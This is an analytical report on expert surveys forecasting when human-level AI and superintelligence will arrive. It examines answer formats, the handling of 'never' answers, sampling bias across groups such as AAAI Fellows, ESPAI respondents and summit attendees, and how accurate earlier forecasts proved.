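Some surveys ask respondents to choose from a few broad bands of time instead of giving years or probabilities. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 participants, 23 chose one of the three bands covering the next 50 years, 50 chose "more than 50 years", and 50 chose "never". The median answer is therefore "more than 50 years", and because that band has no upper limit, no median year can be calculated. Bands also hide respondents' uncertainty, because someone who thinks there is a 45% chance within 50 years may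 tick the same box as someone who thinks there is a 5% chance. The 2016 survey of AAAI Fellows and the 2026 Cybernews survey also used bands.

A "never" option lets people reject the assumption that the milestone will arrive, but its meaning depends on the question. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents could either give a year for each probability or tick "never". Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% year, seven (4.1%) for the 50% year and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% year. Someone who thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever arriving could reasonably tick "never" for the 90% year, because the chance would never get as high as 90%, so that answer doesn't imply that HLMI is impossible.

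Even the share of outright sceptics is uncertain. In an earlier question about which research approaches might lead to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". They probably did not all mean it literally, because only two people answered "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This makes little difference to the median for the 50% year. If the other 163 respondents all gave a year, counting the seven "never" answers as later than any year would move the median only three or four places down the ordered list of answers. The median for the 90% year would move 14 places, so the reported median of 2075 is too early for the whole group and describes only the people who expect the probability to reach 90% at some point.

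Dropping these answers can change a pooled forecast even more. Suppose the third invented respondent had answered "never" for every probability. The average curve would reach 50% after about 35 years if she were included at 0%, but after 17 years if she were dropped.

ESPAI keeps respondents who answer "never". In 2023, the researchers replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years and found that the exact number made no difference. In 2022, they used the latest year that anyone else had given. But the fixed-years format has no place to write "never". Someone who thinks that HLMI has at most a 30% chance of ever arriving can enter 10%, 15% and 20%. The gamma curve fitted to those answers still rises towards 100%, which gives her a 50% date that she doesn't believe in.

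### The same effects in questions about superintelligence

The format effect should also apply to a direct question about superintelligence, since the 2016 researchers found it in all their timing questions, from folding laundry to full automation. The choice of format would affect the gap between HLMI and superintelligence even if a survey used the same format for both. If one format gave 34 years for HLMI and 50 for superintelligence, and the other halved both waits, the gap would shrink from 16 years to eight.

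Surveys usually ask about the gap by giving respondents a number of years and asking for a probability. Müller and Bostrom did this, although for the date of HLMI they gave probabilities and asked for years. If the format affects estimates of the gap as it affects estimates of dates, giving years makes the gap look longer, while giving probabilities makes HLMI look closer. Adding the two answers then combines opposite biases. ESPAI randomized the format for questions about the dates of tasks, occupations and HLMI but not for the gap, so the size of the effect on the gap is unknown.

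Open-ended time bands and "never" answers are likely to cause more problems for superintelligence dates than for human-level AI dates. If superintelligence includes human-level ability, anyone who thinks human-level AI will never arrive must also think superintelligence never will. Others may expect human-level AI but rule out superintelligence. Leaving out "never" answers would then remove more people from the superintelligence question and could make the gap between the two dates look too short.

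Averaging would also hide more of the doubt. Adamczewski points out that an average of probabilities barely distinguishes a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Averaged with a forecast of 10%, a 1% forecast gives 5.5% and a 0.1% forecast gives 5.05%. If many researchers regard superintelligence as extremely unlikely in the next few decades, the pooled forecast for those decades would mostly reflect the researchers who think it more likely.

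## How the choice of respondents moves the date

Different people can give different dates even for the same question in the same format. In 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom gave one questionnaire to four groups, whose median dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) ranged from 2040 to 2050, a modest range compared with the effects of wording. People who work on the dangers of advanced AI give much earlier dates. In February 2026, a group of them gave 2033 for the automation of over 90% of jobs, while researchers in the 2024 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) had given 2098 for the automation of all jobs.

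### Four groups, one questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take their survey: attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

| Group | Responses | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
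|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The groups' median dates for HLMI differ by only four years at the 10% point, but by ten years at the 50% point and 28 at the 90% point. The groups disagreed mainly about how late HLMI might arrive. They also disagreed about how quickly superintelligence would follow.

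The overall median is 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups' medians are eight to ten years later. The AGI group supplied 42% of the responses because it was fairly large and had the highest response rate. A simple average of the four groups' medians is 2047. The paper's abstract gives "around 2040-2050", which is a fairer summary than 2040 alone.

Even the ten-year difference is uncertain. Two of the groups had fewer than 30 respondents, and opinions varied widely within every group. Comparing means instead of medians puts the most-cited authors (2072) a year before the AGI group (2073).

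The philosophy group's date is surprisingly close to those of the technical groups, given that many of its members were critical of big claims about AI. Some of the strongest critics may have refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, replied that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To check whether such refusals were skewing the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy group and the most-cited authors and pressed them to reply, but only three did. Two were most-cited authors, who gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the third, from the philosophy conference, gave a later one. Three answers are too few to settle the matter, and people who give in to a personal email may differ from the 25 who still didn't reply.

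### Where researchers studied

Grace and colleagues report that in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI, published researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2023, the group educated in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined, though the reason is not clear from the survey.

Researchers who studied in Asia were also less likely to take part. Their response rate was 84% of the average, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods by its lead researcher, Katja Grace. Correcting for this would bring the overall date forward by less than a year. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region is known, and would have made up about 46% if everyone had responded at the same rate, while the difference between the groups' dates is 11 years.

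Seniority seems to matter less. In the 2023 survey, neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on the expected date of HLMI.

### Who is missing

A survey of published authors can miss people who ignore the invitation or never get one. In 2023, 15% of the people contacted took part, and in 2024, according to Portfolio, 10% did. Low response rates are common in large surveys, but they mean the respondents could differ considerably from everyone else.

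To check for non-response bias in 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond. Most of the characteristics they checked had no statistically significant link with views on HLMI, so correcting for these differences would probably not move the date far. But this kind of check can't detect whether people who dismiss the subject were less likely to respond than others with similar backgrounds.

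The researchers tried to prevent that by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offering $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to change the results much. Its evidence is mostly about estimates of extinction risk, which were what critics had questioned, and applies less directly to dates.

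A bigger problem is that many people at frontier companies, which develop the most advanced AI systems, are never invited. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the 2024 wave thought this group was probably underrepresented, because the survey takes its names from conferences and journals where these companies publish less and less. Their staff may well expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI would speed up its own development explosively. The study is small and does not compare dates, but it suggests that including more company staff would make the survey's dates earlier, especially for superintelligence.

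Earlier dates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Company researchers see unpublished results, but their careers, and often their money, depend on rapid progress. A milder version of this concern applies to all AI researchers, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent people optimistic about the field's potential.

Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI said they had given "a great deal" of thought, the top answer, to when HLMI or something similar would arrive. Still, many respondents had thought about a related question, the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On that question, 1,113 people answered "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 621 who answered "a little" or "very little".

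Grace and colleagues take the 7.6% as reassurance that the survey didn't mainly attract people with a cause to promote. The figure also means most of the dates came from people who had at most a side interest in the question. Such people are likely to form an opinion as they answer, which would help explain why wording and answer format have such large effects.

### The 2026 summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting of leading figures in AI safety and in the study of existential risks, which are threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The attendees had thought a great deal about the subject when the organizers surveyed them in February 2026, and 59 agreed to make their answers public.

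The survey defined AGI as AI that can "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy". The rest of the definition closely follows ESPAI's wording for full automation of labor, including the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the mean was 2034. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range from 2027 to 2045. Of the respondents, 22% saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 73% saw at least that chance by 2035. The median year for a 25% chance was 2030, among the 48 people who answered that question.

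Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work. One put the difference at one to three years for "computer jobs" alone, and expected robots to be the main obstacle to reaching the 90% threshold. Another pointed out that more than a tenth of jobs need a human-like body, so AI can't reach that threshold through office work alone. For these respondents, counting only cognitive work instead of nearly all work would bring the date forward by years, not decades.

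Drawing respondents from the meeting's guest list probably made the dates earlier. As one reader commented on the published results, people who think AGI is far away are less likely to find AI safety urgent, and so less likely to become leaders in it. People who worry mainly about AI's present harms often work under the name of AI ethics and wouldn't attend such a meeting. The survey's data fit this explanation only loosely. Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

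Another reader objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and then recommended memos promoting some of those ideas. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The objection was mainly about the summit's priorities, but people who read the same forecasts and talk to one another may also converge on similar dates.

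A self-selected audience can give very different estimates of risk from researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The survey adapted an ESPAI question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. The audience's median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% among researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. Small changes to the question and two more years of AI progress may account for part of the difference.

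### Wording or people?

Readers of the summit results also disagreed about why the answers were so close together. One noted that in the 2023 ESPAI, the middle half of respondents' 50% dates ran from around 2045 to after 2120. Another suggested that the wording explained the difference, because ESPAI asked about "all" jobs or tasks and the summit survey asked about a more practical 90%. The first replied that the results differed mainly because the surveys asked different people, not because they were about two years apart.

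The argument from wording is plausible, because two people can agree about when machines will be able to do 90% of jobs and still disagree by a century about the last few. The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee supports this, since the expected wait for 99% of paid tasks was twice the wait for 90%.

That survey also suggests that the summit's early median may have less to do with who attended than it seems. The expected wait for HLMI in ESPAI fell by 60% between 2016 and 2024. If the 25-year wait for 90% automation has shrunk by the same proportion since 2018, ordinary conference attendees would now expect it in about ten years, close to the summit's seven. This estimate is rough because automating jobs is different from automating tasks, and the two surveys drew on different conferences.

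Other evidence suggests that the dates differ because of who was asked. AI Impacts notes that the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, a follow-up to ESPAI, reworded many of the questions. Its milestone was looser, but the resulting date was almost the same as ESPAI's.

None of this explains why the summit answers were so close together. ESPAI's range is wider partly because the researchers it surveyed received different questions. ESPAI asked about both tasks and occupations, in two formats, and each difference moves the date by decades. Everyone at the summit answered the same question in the same format.

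An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would survey summit attendees and ESPAI respondents in the same month and format, and randomly ask half of each group about "over 90%" of jobs and the other half about "all". If the wording is responsible, both groups should give a narrow range for "over 90%" and a wide one for "all". If the choice of respondents is responsible, summit attendees should give a narrow range on both questions and ESPAI respondents a wide one. An easier first step would be to use ESPAI's public data to compare the 7.6% who had given HLMI's timing a great deal of thought with everyone else who answered the same version of the question.

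The narrow range also says little about how certain each person was, since it describes only where people put their 50% year.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

It is too early to check most of the dates for human-level AI, but ESPAI has also asked about narrower milestones, some of which AI has already reached. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for 32 of these milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

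The 2016 forecasts did well. By Alexander's count, respondents predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% range. They had been almost sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then.

The 2022 forecasts did much worse. By the time of the review in 2023, AI had reached nine milestones, all of them earlier than the respondents' median dates. This count is a little unfair because none of the median dates was before 2024, so the review could not have found any forecasts that were too early.

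The evidence against the 2022 respondents is stronger. They expected AI to play poker as well as a World Series winner in 2027, but the judges thought it had done so in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened. That can't explain their forecasts for five other milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years. According to the judges, ChatGPT reached all five when it came out about three months after the survey closed. The grading is subjective, as Alexander admits, and a stricter judge might not agree that the first version of ChatGPT answered factual questions better than an expert. But the forecasts would still be poor if a few disputed cases were graded differently. The order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones also had almost no relation to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1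 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. If "about six years" is the standard answer, respondents in 2016 will say 2022 and respondents in 2022 will say 2028. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, halfway between no change, which a fixed date would produce, and the six-year shift that a fixed wait would produce. On this view, any accuracy in the 2016 forecasts may have been partly luck.

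For mathematics, by contrast, the forecast moved earlier. In 2016, respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest, in 2051. In 2022, they expected it in 2027. Grace and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. The Olympiad is a different contest, but this result makes 2051 look far too late.

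The predicted wait for HLMI doesn't look like a standard answer either, because it has shrunk by more than half since 2016. The 2022 errors don't necessarily mean that even the newer HLMI dates are too late. Most of the milestones that arrived early involved text, code or answering questions, but HLMI also requires physical work, and AI had still not met the 2016 forecast for folding laundry when Alexander wrote.

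## Surveys that asked for the date of superintelligence directly

Surveys rarely ask experts when superintelligence will arrive. One that did was Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey of AAAI Fellows, in which two-thirds of those who replied expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away. In October 2026, Cybernews asked AI researchers about both AGI and superintelligence, and only about one in eight chose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. Neither survey gives a median year, because respondents chose from time ranges.

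News coverage can make such surveys seem more common than they are. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Marc Benioff of Salesforce among the technology leaders who doubt superintelligence, but his remark was about the hype around AGI. Readers can tell whether a survey result is a forecast of superintelligence by checking which milestone respondents were asked about.

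### One question to 193 Fellows

In March 2016, the AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are senior researchers honoured for major contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey's single question quoted Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence and asked when respondents expected it.

Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. The percentages below come from AI Impacts, and the numbers of people follow from them.

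| Answer | Share | Fellows | Dates covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | Up to March 2026 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | March 2026 to March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | After March 2041 |
| Never | 25% | 20 | None |

Counting "never" as the latest answer, the median of the 80 answers is "more than 25 years". This puts the median date some time after March 2041, but the answers aren't precise enough to narrow the range. The median stays in the same band if the 20 "never" answers are left out.

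The 113 Fellows who didn't reply are also very unlikely to have changed the result. For the median of all 193 to fall within 25 years, 91 of them (81%) would have had to choose one of the two earlier bands, compared with 7.5% of the Fellows who did reply. The share answering "never" is less certain, because Fellows who thought the subject was silly may have ignored the survey or been especially keen to say so.

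The main weakness is that the band most people chose covers everything from 2041 to the distant future, so a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 gave the same answer as one who expected it in 2300. The 2006 poll at the AI@50 conference divided answers beyond 25 years into two bands. Müller and Bostrom report that, of the 64 participants who expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence eventually but not within 25 years, 14 chose 26 to 50 years and 50 chose more than 50 years. If the 54 Fellows had been divided in the same proportions, about 42 of them would have expected superintelligence after 2066, and the median for all 80 would also have been after 2066. This is only an illustration, because the Fellows answered a different question ten years later, and they could equally well have had the 2040s in mind.

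The answer "never" is also ambiguous. Some of the 20 Fellows may have believed superintelligence was impossible, while others may have given it, say, a 40% chance of ever arriving.

The question also named Bostrom, which may have affected the replies. At least one Fellow disliked his ideas enough to compare him to Donald Trump, in a comment Etzioni quoted. Müller and Bostrom had invented the term "high-level machine intelligence" partly to avoid this kind of problem, because familiar terms might lead respondents to associate their questionnaire with a particular group or opinion. Fellows who associated "Superintelligence" with Bostrom's warnings may have been more willing to answer "never", but Etzioni's survey had no second version to test this.

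The ten-year band ended in March 2026, so that part of the forecast can now be checked. None of the 80 Fellows expected superintelligence by then, and they appear to have been right. Seven months later, about 94% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey did not say that superintelligence existed, even though that survey's definition was easier to meet. This is weak evidence of the Fellows' forecasting skill, since in 2016 it was fairly safe to predict that superintelligence was more than ten years away.

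### Etzioni's conclusion and the reply

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, where he argued that experts didn't consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. His evidence was that 74 of the 80 Fellows had chosen "more than 25 years" or "never", and he regarded 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also presented the results as an answer to Bostrom, whose 2014 book had used surveys of AI researchers as evidence about when human-level AI would arrive.

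In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to both the survey and the conclusion. Russell had taken the survey and chosen "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reasoning, this meant that Russell didn't consider superintelligent AI a threat, but he did.

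Dafoe and Russell mainly objected that a distant danger can still be serious. They argued that ignoring a catastrophe because experts believe it is more than 25 years away would also justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close, and had written that he thought the expert medians put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about danger, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. In that earlier survey, more than half of the most-cited authors saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would have a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity.

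The objection about danger is convincing. We can't tell from a date whether a technology will be harmful, and people may need to start preparing decades in advance. Whether 25 years is "foreseeable" depends on the purpose. It may be too far ahead to predict how a superintelligence would work, but governments routinely plan power stations and pensions over longer periods. Etzioni's phrase would suit a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2300 much better than one who expected it in 2045, and his survey couldn't distinguish between them.

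Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts considered superintelligent AI "inevitable". This goes too far in the other direction, because a Fellow who thought superintelligence had a 60% chance of ever arriving could reasonably have chosen "more than 25 years".

They also warned against assuming that a powerful technology will never arrive. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. The example shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often this happens, because it was chosen with hindsight.

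Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was conciliatory. He apologized for quoting the comparison with Trump and said he had already apologized to Bostrom. He thought the two sides agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which he called the key point of his article. He acknowledged that they still differed on many details, saying only that "time will tell". He did not defend his claim about the foreseeable horizon or address the argument that his results matched the earlier surveys.

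### Do the answers fit the earlier dates for human-level AI?

Dafoe and Russell called Etzioni's results "entirely consistent" with the surveys that Bostrom had cited. They noted that more than half of Bostrom's respondents had given a date more than 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Researchers with those views should also expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years, since it can't arrive before human-level AI.

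The most-cited authors are the best comparison because, like the Fellows, they were senior researchers. In 2013, their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2050, so at least half of them expected HLMI to take more than 25 years. The claim also holds narrowly for all four of Müller and Bostrom's groups combined, whose median of 2040 was two or three years past the 25-year mark.

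If the Fellows had the same views about HLMI as the most-cited authors, at least half of them would expect HLMI, and therefore superintelligence, no earlier than 2050. Those Fellows would have to choose "more than 25 years" or "never". The surveys are consistent, since 92.5% of the Fellows chose one of those two answers.

This test was easy to pass, because any share from 50% to 100% would have satisfied it. The two groups would have conflicted only if most Fellows had expected superintelligence by early 2041, about nine years before the most-cited authors' median date for the easier milestone.

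The authors' answers about what would follow HLMI allow a slightly stricter test. Müller and Bostrom report that this group's median estimates were a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance within thirty. An author who gave those answers and was sure that HLMI would arrive in 2030, an unusually early date, would not see a 50% chance of superintelligence until about 2060. Only someone who expected both an early HLMI and a quick advance beyond it would have chosen "10–25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Such people should be a small minority, which roughly fits the result of six out of 80 Fellows.

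Neither test covers dates after 2041, and Etzioni's percentages could have been the same whether the Fellows' real median was 2045 or 2100. A median of 2045 would mean that they expected superintelligence five years before the most-cited authors expected HLMI, which is a sharp disagreement. The two groups may have agreed if the median was 2100.

The "never" answers seem to agree less closely. A quarter of the Fellows thought superintelligence would never arrive, but only 4.1% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose "never" for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. People can expect HLMI and still rule out superintelligence, so these results don't contradict each other. Some of the difference could also come from the mention of Bostrom or from the choice of respondents, since the 4.1% covers all four groups, not only the most-cited authors.

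Comparing "never" answers across surveys is unreliable. At AI@50, 41% of participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Ten years later, only 25% of Fellows ruled out superintelligence, although it sounds harder to achieve. The phrase "every aspect" may have made AI@50 participants think of consciousness or emotion, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require. The share who expected its milestone within 25 years was almost the same in each poll, at 7.3% and 7.5%.

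Dafoe and Russell were therefore right that the surveys don't conflict. A late date for superintelligence is no reason to reject an earlier date for human-level AI. But Etzioni's results don't confirm the HLMI date of 2050, because they would fit 2045 or 2090 equally well.

### The Cybernews survey of 2026

Cybernews surveyed its 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and asked the same people about both AGI and superintelligence.

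According to Playtech, the survey defined superintelligence as a system that would considerably exceed the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. Its definition of AGI is equally broad but requires only the level of a well-trained person, so the two milestones differ mainly in how good the system has to be. The standard for superintelligence is as high as the one in Etzioni's survey but less broad, since Etzioni's covered "practically every field."

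The press reports on the survey include only some of the answers. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the percentages, which are consistent with 103 answers about AGI and 102 about superintelligence.

| Answer | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Already exists | 22.3% (23) | 5.9% (6) |
| Within two years | 24.3% (25) | Not reported |
| In three to five years | 19.4% (20) | Not reported |
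| In six to ten years | Not reported | 20.6% (21) |
| In more than 25 years | Not reported | 12.7% (13) |
| Not achievable | 3.9% (4) | Not reported |
| Total not reported | 30.1% (31) | 60.8% (62) |

The clearest difference is in the top row. Of the 23 people who said that AGI already exists, at least 16 did not say the same of superintelligence. Most of this group therefore see a gap between AGI and superintelligence, even when both definitions cover a similar range of work.

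The median answer for AGI falls in the three-to-five-year band by only a small margin. It would have fallen in the two-year band if four more people had chosen "within two years" or "already exists", or if eight or more of the unreported answers were "don't know" and an analyst left them out.

The median for superintelligence depends on answers missing from the press reports. The 62 people unaccounted for must have chosen a date within five years, a date between 11 and 25 years away, "never" or, if the survey offered it, "don't know". The number who expected superintelligence within five years, not counting those who think it already exists, would settle much of the question:

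- If about 45 or more of the 62 did, the median is within five years.
- If between about 25 and 45 did, it is six to ten years.
- If fewer than about 25 did, it is more than ten years away.

Playtech describes expectations for superintelligence as more reserved than those for AGI, but all three possibilities fit that description. 45 people expected AGI within five years without thinking that it already existed. The number who expected superintelligence within five years isn't necessarily lower, because it may well include people who think AGI is already here. If it were lower, the median for superintelligence would be six years or more.

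If the median for superintelligence is six to ten years, it comes one to seven years after the median for AGI. That gap would be much shorter than the one in the 2013 survey, where the most-cited authors gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after HLMI. But too many answers are missing from the Cybernews survey to estimate the gap yet.

### What the other answers add

Cybernews also asked what it would take to reach each milestone. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% of respondents thought superintelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough, compared with 52.4% for AGI. This is further evidence that many respondents see superintelligence as more than a slightly better AGI.

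Researchers who think superintelligence requires a breakthrough could still expect it soon, as some probably do with AGI. Of the 103 respondents, 54 thought AGI required a breakthrough and 68 thought it already exists or will within five years, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Most of them probably expect the breakthrough to come soon.

Some respondents may also have answered carelessly or used their own definitions. Although 23 people said that AGI exists, only 20 said that current methods are definitely enough to reach it, so at least three people gave answers that seem inconsistent. Three answers make little difference to a figure like 52.4%, but three is half the number of people who think superintelligence already exists.

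Another question was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to create a more capable version of itself, which continues the process with little human involvement. Bostrom and others have suggested that this could lead quickly from human-level AI to superintelligence. Playtech reports that 26.2% of respondents, or 27 people, thought AI could already do this, more than the number who thought AGI existed. At least 20 of the 27 did not say that superintelligence exists. They may still expect it soon, but they evidently don't think it arrives as soon as AI begins to improve itself.

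### How much weight the Cybernews figures can bear

Cybernews had about 100 respondents, so chance alone could have changed its results a lot. If it had drawn them at random from all AI researchers, the share of researchers who think superintelligence already exists could plausibly be anything from 2% to 12%. The share who think AGI exists or will within two years, 46.6% in the survey, could be anything from 37% to 56%.

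A bigger concern is that the respondents probably weren't a random sample. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports how many people Cybernews invited, how it found them or what share replied. Europeans made up 43.7% of the respondents, Asians 26.2% and North Americans 21.4%. The survey also took place during an intense public argument about AI risk. Alliancy mentions the recent resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had spoken of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond then.

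The 2024 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI had about fifteen times as many respondents as the Cybernews survey and a documented method of inviting them. Even so, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that the 2024 sample doesn't represent the whole AI industry. The Cybernews results need even more caution. The most useful of them compare the same group's answers about AGI and superintelligence, because a skewed sample would affect both answers, though not necessarily equally.

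### From 67.5% to 12.7% in ten years

In 2016, 67.5% of the Fellows expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, compared with only 12.7% of the Cybernews respondents in 2026. Many researchers have probably moved their dates much earlier, given how much AI has improved, but comparing the two percentages exaggerates the change.

Part of the fall would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind. "More than 25 years" meant after 2041 in Etzioni's 2016 survey and means after 2051 in Cybernews's 2026 survey. A researcher who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen that band in 2016 but an earlier one in 2026. Nobody knows how many of the 54 Fellows expected it between 2041 and 2051.

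The easier definition should also have made the 2026 dates earlier. The respondents differed too, as Etzioni surveyed researchers with long careers and major honours, while Cybernews had much lower entry requirements.

The missing "never" answers also affect the comparison. If a quarter of the Cybernews respondents had also answered "never", about 38% would have expected superintelligence in more than 25 years or not at all, still far below the 92.5% of Fellows who did in 2016. The typical expected date has therefore probably moved earlier, but the surveys can't show by how many years.

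### Earlier polls on AI beyond human level

Two older polls came close to asking about superintelligence. In one, from August 2007, Bruce Klein, who worked with the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, asked people when they expected "greater–than–human level AI". Müller and Bostrom describe his poll as informal, with a few numerical results and some interesting comments. Unlike Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, Klein's question didn't require AI to be much more capable than humans, so a respondent could reasonably have given the same date for it as for human-level AI.

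In 2009, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at a conference on AGI. The participants answered on paper and not anonymously, and the response rate is unknown. Müller and Bostrom list the dates by which the group saw a 50% chance of AI reaching three milestones:

- passing a third-grade school exam, meant for nine-year-olds, by 2030;
- passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a human, by 2040;
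- doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

Nobel-level research is the closest of these to superintelligence, but it only requires AI to match the best human scientists, not surpass them, and it doesn't require exceptional ability in other fields. The group expected it only five years after AI passes the Turing test, which Baum and his colleagues treated as covering all intelligent human behaviour. This suggests that the participants expected AI to advance quickly from ordinary human ability to the highest. However, the 21 participants were attending a conference devoted to building general AI, so they were probably more optimistic than most researchers.

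Their date for the school exam now looks too late. Scott Alexander judged that AI could write a good high-school history essay by 2023, which should be harder than most of the tasks in a nine-year-old's exam.

Combining these dates with those from another poll can give absurd results. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 participants at another conference, many of whom, according to Müller and Bostrom, had also been at the 2009 one. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. Combining that date with the 2009 poll's date for Nobel-level research would imply that AI will do Nobel-level research five years before it reaches human level.

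## Surveys that asked how long superintelligence would take after human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey and the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) both asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In both surveys, the median estimate was a 10% chance within two years. For thirty years, the median was 75% in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 50% or 60% in ESPAI, depending on the wave. These results are odd because ESPAI starts from a much more capable kind of human-level AI, which should reach superintelligence sooner.

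### Müller and Bostrom's question

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. They asked for the chance, within two years of HLMI and within thirty, of machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The figures for the four groups are medians.

| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
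|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| All, median | 10% | 75% |
| All, mean | 19% | 62% |

The mean for two years was almost twice the median because a minority thought superintelligence would follow very quickly. For thirty years, the mean was lower than the median because some people gave very low probabilities. Opinions differed widely. The standard deviation of the thirty-year answers was 35 percentage points, compared with a maximum of about 50 if half the respondents had answered 0% and half 100%.

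The overall median of 75% also depends heavily on the people from the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the responses. The other three groups all had medians of 60% or lower, and a simple average of the four medians is 64%.

The paper's abstract summarizes these answers by saying that experts expect superintelligence "in less than 30 years thereafter". If "expect" means seeing a better than even chance, this is true of the whole sample by either the median or the mean, but only narrowly true of the philosophy and Greek groups. It isn't true of the most-cited authors, whom most readers would probably think of as the experts. Their median was exactly 50%, and some of them may have answered 50% because they had no idea.

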